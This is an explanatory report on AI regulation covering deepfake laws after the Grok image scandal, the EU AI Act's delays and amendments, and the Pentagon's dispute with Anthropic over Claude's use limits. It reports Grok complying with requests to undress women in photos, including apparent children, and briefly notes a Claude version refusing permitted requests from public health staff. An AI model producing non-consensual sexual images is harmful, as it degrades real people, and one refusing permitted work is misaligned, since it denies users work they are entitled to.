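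The Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, of identifiable people without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not ban the tools that make the images, and a victim has to find an image before asking a website to remove it.

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok often complied and published the results in its replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

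Governments responded within days. Most of the dates below come from *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), a Reuters survey published in The Herald.

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India tells X to remove the images and report back within 72 hours |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, and Malaysia follows a day later |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opens an investigation |
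| 14 January | California's governor and attorney general demand answers from xAI |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 3 February | French police search X's Paris office, and the UK's privacy regulator opens its own investigation |

xAI first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, dismissed as "not a solution", according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. On 14 January xAI said it had restricted image editing and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing in places where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access later that month.

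These governments could move quickly because they already had powers to use. In June 2025, Britain's Parliament had already passed a law making it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, after the scandal. Investigations take longer than blocks, because a regulator has to prove that a company broke the law. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok case on 14 October, nine months after opening it.

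### The EU bans the tools

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, but BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* explained that these did not include sexual deepfakes. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the Act's negotiators had not expected such images to spread so quickly. The EU was already preparing amendments, mainly to simplify the Act, and legislators added a ban to them. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and adopted the law on 8 July. The ban applied from 2 December.

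The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person has explicitly consented. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Companies may not offer a system in the EU whose purpose is to produce such material. They also may not offer a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce this material with it and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. The rule on general generators is aimed at cases like Grok, whose makers did not design it as a nudifier.

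But the law exempts realistic pictures of partly naked people if their intimate parts are hidden, so it would not cover the images of women in bikinis or underwear that many Grok users requested on X. Legislators made the ban easier to define by leaving out such images, but many victims found these degrading too.

On 2 December, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most popular nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. To avoid undressing a real person, the investigators tested ten sites with an AI-generated photograph. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude version for free. Because the woman in the picture did not exist, the test cannot show that the sites broke the law, but it suggests that their checks are little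 more than a box users tick to say they have consent.

The EU's ban on AI nudification apps cannot be judged on its first day, but Lena Schilling, an Austrian MEP whom deepfakes have targeted, told NewsIreland.EU that "a ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras" (*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudifiers off their services (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). Questioning these companies may work better than fining the nudifier businesses. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that for small companies it is whichever is lower. A nudifier business with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most €70,000, and its owners may be hard to find.

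### Counting the months

The length of the law's delay depends on the starting date. Late 2017 is a fair choice for both harms, because Replika opened and face-swapped pornography appeared around then. September 2022 is also fair, because Character.AI had just opened and powerful image generators had just become free to download.

| Rule | Months from November 2017 | Months from September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
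| Virginia's deepfake offence (July 2019) | 20 | already in force |
| Take It Down Act: crime of publishing (May 2025) | 90 | 32 |
| New York's companion law (November 2025) | 96 | 38 |
| California's SB 243 (January 2026) | 98 | 40 |
| Take It Down Act: 48-hour removal (May 2026) | 102 | 44 |
| EU ban on the tools (December 2026) | 109 | 51 |

Apart from Virginia's law, the rules on deepfakes did not come much sooner than those on companion chatbots, and the strictest came last. The law's response to deepfakes looks quick because people time it from a scandal.

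| Event and the law that followed | Bill or political deal | Law adopted | Duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida lawsuit (October 2024), SB 243 | 3 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| School cases (October 2023), Take It Down Act | 8 months | 19 months | 31 months for removal |
| Grok images (January 2026), EU ban | 4 months | 6 months | 11 months |

Measuring the law's response time from a scandal leaves out the years when people were harmed but got little attention. But it does show how fast a legislature can work once it decides to act. The EU took six months to adopt its ban, partly because a suitable bill was already going through the legislature.

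### Why lawmakers went further on deepfakes

The larger difference is in what the laws require. The EU banned a type of product for everyone, while California makes operators of companion chatbots give notices, follow a safety procedure and send reports.

Agreement that something is wrong does not explain this by itself. The House passed the Take It Down Act 409 to 2, but SB 243 and New York's ban for minors faced almost as little opposition when legislators voted. Agreement did not guarantee a quick response either. Few people defended sexual deepfakes in 2018, but American women still waited seven years for a federal law.

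Lawmakers seem to have acted when they did because victims had become visible. In both cases, bills followed soon after families spoke publicly about what had happened to their children. Politicians were sometimes victims of deepfakes themselves. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and linked 50 to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. That count includes matches on pages that merely placed a link to a nudifier beside a politician's biography. The team found live fake images of only eight MEPs, all women.

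Existing law helps explain the earliest responses. Virginia only had to extend an offence it already had. In February 2023, five months after Character.AI opened, Italy's data protection authority used European privacy law to order the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. Its objections included the lack of age checks. Regulators could therefore act quickly on companions too, as long as they treated the problem as one of data, but no existing law dealt with an app that encouraged a lonely person to stay online.

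A narrow target also made the deepfake laws easier to write. The EU regulation can list the body parts it covers, and the list will not go out of date when image generators improve. To regulate companion chatbots, California had to define "social needs" and exempt customer service bots, some video game characters and smart speakers. The customer service exemption covers bots that people use only for such purposes, so courts may have to decide whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot.

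That difficulty reflects a disagreement about what relationships are for. Almost nobody thinks people have a legitimate interest in making sexual deepfakes of others, but people do disagree about whether comfort from a machine is a poor imitation of friendship or good in its own right. On the day he signed SB 243, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it would amount to banning minors from using chatbots. Eight months later, legislators in New York, a similar state with much the same evidence, voted to ban minors from using companion chatbots. California also dropped a clause on manipulative engagement, which would have required someone to decide when a chatbot's affection becomes exploitation.

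Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially when the laws come from different countries. But the sequence suggests that lawmakers can act within about a year on a harm people already know how to describe. With companion chatbots, they have so far mainly regulated problems that resemble older ones, such as suicide risk and children's exposure to sexual content, and have not regulated the relationship between user and chatbot.

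### Free expression, age checks and lonely users

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the Take It Down Act could remove lawful speech. A website has 48 hours to act and risks a penalty for leaving an illegal image up but not for deleting a lawful one, so it may delete news photographs or satire whenever someone complains. Trump added to these groups' concern in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself. Supporters reply that a fake nude can spread through a school in an afternoon, so a slow procedure would protect nobody. A penalty for false complaints would reduce the risk to lawful speech without lengthening the deadline. The EU regulation describes its own restriction on expression as "closely tailored", since it exempts consensual images, cartoons and art that does not realistically show an identifiable person.

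The free speech question for companion chatbots is whether a machine's output counts as speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Florida case declined to rule so early in the case that it does, and let most of the mother's claims proceed. Because the case settled, it will not produce a final answer. If other courts treat chatbot conversations as protected speech, they could strike down laws that ban companion chatbots for minors, even though most voters support those laws.

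Age checks create a privacy problem, because a company cannot exclude children without checking adults too. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor held for age checks. A similar leak from a companion service would be worse, since it could connect people's names to their most intimate conversations. Ambrose, who works for a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, argues that age verification and blanket bans failed on social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. One alternative is to check age once, on the device. California passed a law in 2025 that will require operating systems to send apps a user's age bracket, without requiring an identity document. That would reveal much less, though a child could avoid the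 restrictions if a parent entered the wrong age.

Restrictions may also take support away from people who have little else. People can become strongly attached to chatbots, and when Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users described the change as the loss of a partner. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because home is unsafe could be worse off after a ban, especially if the alternative is an unregulated website. Supporters answer that the bans apply only to minors, and that a product designed to hold attention is a poor substitute for a counsellor. Neither side has evidence from a good trial with teenagers. Character.AI avoided a sudden break in 2025 by cutting under-18s' chat time in stages over about four weeks before ending it. The company could have used those weeks to study, with families' consent, how the teenagers who lost their companions were coping.

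## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU amended to ban nudifiers, has taken much longer than the ban. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, and its last major rules will not apply until August 2028. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, had to agree on the text. They added a chapter after ChatGPT appeared, and later postponed many of the rules the Commission had originally proposed.

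### Rules for products with a fixed purpose

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk.

| Level of risk | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Banned | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour |
| High | Allowed if the provider meets requirements before selling it | Software that marks exams, sorts job applications or assesses borrowers |
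| Limited | Allowed if people are told about it | Chatbots |
| Minimal | No new duties | Spam filters |

The high-risk level also covered AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulated, such as lifts and medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, document how it worked and make sure people could oversee it.

A system's risk level depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* traces this idea to product safety law. This approach suits a program sold for marking exams, because the company knows that pupils' futures may depend on the marks and can test the program on real exam papers. A regulator can also tell from the sales brochure how risky the program is.

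The idea works badly for a system that can mark exams, sort job applications and write poems, because the risk depends on what each user asks for. In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) give the example of a customer service chatbot that someone reuses for mental health advice, which raises the risk sharply even if the software stays the same.

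### ChatGPT and the chapter on general-purpose models

Legislators had noticed this problem before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and they first responded by leaving such systems out of the Act. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November 2021, stated that general-purpose AI had no intended purpose and that selling it should not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

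On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the Council of the EU adopted a position that would apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI that might become part of a high-risk system. This was too soon to be a response to ChatGPT, so the Council had evidently changed its mind during the previous year. But it left the Commission to work out later how the requirements would apply.

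ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). Parliament reportedly considered adding AI-generated text that readers could mistake for human writing to the high-risk list. Helberger and Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that generative AI did not fit the existing risk levels. Someone might use almost any such system in a high-risk area, so a cautious regulator would have to class them all as high-risk, which could mean serious over-regulation. They proposed a separate category with its own duties. By late April, Parliament's negotiators had dropped the idea of treating general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

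The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models. Their providers must write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents.

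The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros.

Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can add it up before release, while people may discover what a model can do only once they use it. It is also a rough measure. If a model needs 1.5 × 10^25 operations to reach a certain ability, and researchers then find a training method that halves the work, the next model with the same ability needs only 0.75 × 10^25 and falls below the threshold of 10^25. *Article 51* still allows the European Commission to place such a model in the stricter group if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It also requires the Commission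 to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, though the threshold was still 10^25 in late July 2026.

### Seven years from proposal to full application

The EU published the AI Act on 12 July 2024, and it came into force on 1 August. Its parts apply from different dates because legislators gave companies and national authorities more time to prepare. The last column shows the time elapsed since the proposal of 21 April 2021.

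| Stage | Date | Months from proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 12 July 2024 | 39 |
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Most other rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 79 (originally 63) |
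| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 87 (originally 75) |

Even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, METR's time horizon would have doubled more than five times between the AI Act's proposal and its publication.

The duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after ChatGPT's release, which is quick for a new chapter in an EU law. But companies got guidance late. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission adopted its guidelines on 18 July 2025, 15 days before the duties applied. The Commission had published a voluntary code of practice, which sets out ways to comply, shortly before the guidelines.

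The rules on hiring and exam software were in the proposal from the start, but they will start to apply 28 months after the rules on models that the Council at first wanted to exempt. If the speed of AI were the main cause of delay, the rules for the newest technology should have come last.

### Technical standards that arrived late

Much of the delay came from technical standards. The Act sets out in general terms what high-risk systems must achieve, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and standards turn those aims into detailed procedures. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the part of the law it covers. A company may use another method but must show that it is good enough.

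In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first draft for public consultation came out on 30 October 2025 (CMS, *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*).

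CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished standard in July 2026. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). That was 41 months after the Commission requested it and more than two months after the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

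This standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work so that its AI systems comply. The remaining standards were unfinished in October, so a maker of hiring software has an official guide to organising its compliance work but not the full set of standards on the product itself.

The timetable was optimistic from the start. The Commission asked for the standards 14 months before the Act was published, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating, so the drafters had to begin without knowing exactly what the law would require.

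### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the regulation's preamble, the postponement was due to the late standards and member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

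Legislators separated the AI amendments from a wider package on digital law to pass them before 2 August 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). In comments to the Council of the EU, Finland opposed adding new bans because negotiating them would take time. Parliament and the Council still added a ban on sexual deepfake tools.

Parliament voted for the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it was signed on 8 July, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. European Parliament (2026) records confirm the June vote, though Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which seems to be a mistake. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline it was meant to move. It took about eight months from proposal to signature, compared with 39 months from proposal to publication for the original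 Act.

The Commission had wanted the new starting date to depend on when the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. But if the remaining standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

### Whether the delay fixed anything or weakened protection

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments to the Act "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments, which mostly changed when companies must comply, only gave the EU more time.

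Many civil society groups have the opposite worry. In November 2025, more than a hundred of them, including European Digital Rights, warned that the Commission's wider digital package would seriously roll back people's rights. They objected to planned changes in privacy law as well as to the AI amendments, and wrote before Parliament and the Council revised the text.

The preamble to the final regulation insists that the changes do not reduce protection, but several of them do loosen duties:

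- Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support such knowledge.
- Fewer AI components count as safety components. Those that only make a product more convenient or efficient do not.
- Providers that consider a system on the high-risk list harmless enough to escape the rules must still register it, but with less information.
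- Most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines by August 2028.

Some of these changes are sensible. A feature that saves electricity in a lift probably does not need the same checks as one that stops the doors from crushing someone. The treatment of older products is more troubling. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply can keep selling that model under a grace period without meeting those rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Postponing the rules by 16 months gives companies longer to qualify for this exemption and rewards them for launching early and leaving a product as it is. This is the entrenchment that Collingridge described, since products already on sale are the hardest to change.

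Raposo and the civil society groups can both be right, because the requirements she considers excessive are still largely in place, but the people they were meant to protect will wait longer for that protection.

### Which parts of the Act lasted

The 2021 proposal assumed that every AI system has a purpose its maker can state. That assumption became outdated fastest, and legislators had to write a new chapter within three years. The original list of bans also proved incomplete, and the timetable depended on standards that did not exist. The computing threshold is still in the Act, but better training methods will keep making it less informative unless the Commission updates it.

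The list of high-risk uses has lasted better. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a current overview of the law, still classes exam marking, hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. These decisions can change someone's life whether the software is a simple statistical formula or a large language model. Lawmakers who start from the decision don't have to predict how engineers will build the software. But nobody knows yet whether the Act's requirements for these uses work, because companies have not had to meet them.

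### The case that the law was too slow

The criticism that the EU acted too slowly is hard to rebut in the case of hiring software. Companies were using such software well before 2021, and its dangers were publicly known. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs. The EU's requirements for hiring software will apply nine years after that report, although the basic problem has changed little.

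Currie and colleagues blame the pacing problem more generally. They argue that regulators usually act after serious harm has occurred, and that many lack the expertise to examine AI systems they did not build. The Act's history supports them on general-purpose models, which legislators took seriously only after millions of people were using one. But a slow standards committee and unprepared national authorities would have delayed rules even for a technology that developed much more slowly.

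Europeans had some legal protection in the meantime. EU law already banned discrimination in hiring, and in spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to block ChatGPT temporarily, about four months after its release. Some scholars conclude from such examples that a special law on AI is unnecessary.

### The case that law should not chase technology

In *Law Proofing the Future* (*Harvard Journal on Legislation*, 2026), Dickinson argues that lawmakers respond to new technologies in a familiar pattern of wonder, fear and legislation. His examples run from the printing press to lifts and ChatGPT. He thinks the resulting laws are often worse than the problems they address. Legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, so they write rules for the current version, and those rules are hard to update. Large companies have the most influence over the rules and can best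 afford to comply, which protects them from smaller rivals.

Dickinson prefers general law on matters such as fraud, negligence and contract. Courts can apply a broad test such as reasonableness to machines that its authors never imagined, whereas a rule about a particular technique may be useless by the time it takes effect. He would let people use a new technology until it demonstrably causes harm. He thinks new laws should be "rare, modest, and general".

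One of his examples is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from the 1980s. It punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. Prosecutors used it against a police officer who was allowed to search a database of number plates but did so for private reasons. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that this was not a crime under the Act. The Court feared that the government's reading would criminalize breaking a website's terms of use, for instance by embellishing a dating profile.

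The case shows how a law can come to apply far beyond its original target as people use a technology in new ways. It also shows the weakness of relying on courts. Lower courts disagreed about the phrase for decades before the Supreme Court settled the matter by six votes to three, and until then people could not be sure what was illegal. The phrase was vague, and the same vagueness that makes general tests adaptable caused this uncertainty.

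Relying on courts also requires someone to bring a case. Dickinson praises courts because they resolve disputes "with known facts", but a woman may never learn that a program rejected her application, let alone why. The Commission similarly notes in its overview of the Act that it is often impossible to find out how an AI system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to establish. If the high-risk rules make companies keep records of how their systems work, those records would provide the evidence needed to enforce existing discrimination law. The choice between special and general law is therefore less stark than Dickinson suggests.

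### The value of waiting

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes an economic argument for waiting to regulate AI. A company unsure about building a factory can often wait until it knows more, and economists call the right to decide later a "real option". Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators also have this option, and that when they pass a rule, they give up the chance to write a better one after learning where the problems are. He was writing mainly about AI bills in American states, and he points out that more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI.

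Rinehart gives no figures, but an invented example shows what his argument depends on. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new use of AI is dangerous. A rule against it would prevent €10 million of harm if the use is dangerous and waste €6 million if it is not. Passing the rule now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6, or €2 million on average.

If regulators instead wait a year to find out, they avoid passing a useless rule. Suppose €3 million of the harm would occur during that year. They could still prevent the other €7 million, so waiting is worth 0.5 × €7 million, or €3.5 million, and is the better choice. But if €8 million of the harm would occur during that year, waiting is worth only €1 million. With these numbers, regulators should act at once if the delay would allow more than €6 million of the harm.

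Waiting therefore makes most sense when harm builds up slowly, people can repair it, and regulators will learn something in the meantime. Many new products meet these conditions, but a technology is less likely to meet them if people quickly come to depend on it or if it changes the standards by which they would judge it. Rinehart replies to critics that existing powers can deal with harm during the wait, but this is true only if someone notices the harm.

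The EU settled the high-risk requirements in 2024 and then delayed applying them, so it has not had the main benefit of waiting. Companies had to prepare for rules whose details were missing, and regulators gained no experience of how the rules worked.

### Laws that regulators can update

The cost of a mistaken rule also depends on how easily regulators can correct it. If those in the example could withdraw a useless rule after it had wasted only €2 million, acting now would be worth €4 million and would be better than waiting. This is a reason to write laws that officials can update without starting again.

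The chapter on general-purpose models allows for changes in technology in two ways. The Commission can change the computing threshold without proposing a new law, although Parliament and the Council can object. Providers can also use the code of practice to show how they comply, and its drafters can revise it much faster than Parliament can amend an act. These tools partly address Dickinson's objection that rules on technology soon go out of date.

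However, the threshold changes only if officials use their power to update it, which they have not yet done. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the code does not give companies the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

Flexibility can also make decisions less democratic. Dickinson warns that when regulators rely on informal guidance instead of open lawmaking, the public finds it harder to see who decided what and to hold them to account. Technical standards raise much the same problem. Deciding how much error a hiring program may make, and how evenly that error must fall on men and women, involves fairness as well as engineering. A committee of specialists, many of whom work for the companies concerned, may make these decisions in a document that few voters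 will read.

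## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In late 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began arguing over what the military could do with Claude. American law had no specific ban on autonomous weapons, and the EU's AI Act does not cover systems that governments use only for defence or national security. Some of the most concrete limits on military AI at the time were therefore in a company's terms of use. Officials and executives fought over those limits by email, on social media and then in two federal courts, before Congress had decided either of the questions behind the dispute.

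### Two uses Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

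In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably. That objection would weaken as models improved. His objection to surveillance, which would grow stronger with better models, was that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency can often legally buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and a model could combine them with other records into a profile of almost everyone.

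On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military needed it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own companies to refuse the same two uses.

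The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, justified the designation in a four-page memo. He feared Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael later added that Anthropic had expected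 officials to call for permission if they needed an exception to its limits. If so, he had a reasonable complaint, because commanders can't wait for a company's answer during a battle. But two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

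| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military purchasing law that grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
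| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and had wrongly denied Anthropic a chance to respond before penalising it. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It also did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see, alter or switch off a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it.

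The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing the war with Iran. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the court's September ruling, which held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that even without an off switch, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges took seriously Hegseth's warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

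That worry has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. However, the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two contract limits. The majority's reasoning would also cover every other AI developer, because they all shape their models through training. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

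The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services and a group of Catholic theologians. Only one outside brief supported the government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

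Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. It added Grok and ChatGPT to its AI portal at the end of August, and in September *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move to other models was almost complete. If Anthropic wins, it may regain its right to compete for military work, but the military will already have switched to its rivals' models.

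### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform made by the data company Palantir. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Claude was part of Maven and that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

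A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. How carefully people could check them depends on how many teams shared the work. Ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes per target, and 50 teams would have had 72 minutes.

On that first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press later reconstructed the strike, which killed more than 100 schoolchildren, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016, Air Force Times reported. The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war and says that humans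 make the final decisions, according to Fox News.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials and other insiders who spoke to the press, usually anonymously. The Washington Post (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary investigation appeared to show that American forces had hit the school, probably because of an intelligence error. The Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Three sources told CNN that officials had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Both accounts may be true, since commanders could have missed the note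 about this building and also disregarded general alerts that their data were out of date.

More than 120 House Democrats asked in March 2026 whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

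The public therefore does not know whether AI selected the school. An outdated database entry could have misled a human planner as easily as a model. AI may still have contributed indirectly, by producing targets faster than people could check the records behind them. The Decoder also reports that some targeting experts want more AI, which could compare targets with public maps and flag possible schools for a person to check.

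If a person approved the strike, as the military's general account implies, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not have prevented it. Anthropic had never objected to Claude helping people choose targets. Its dispute with the Pentagon was about weapons that attack without human approval. The more immediate question in the war was how much a person must check before approving a machine's suggestion.

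### Whether governments or suppliers should set the limits

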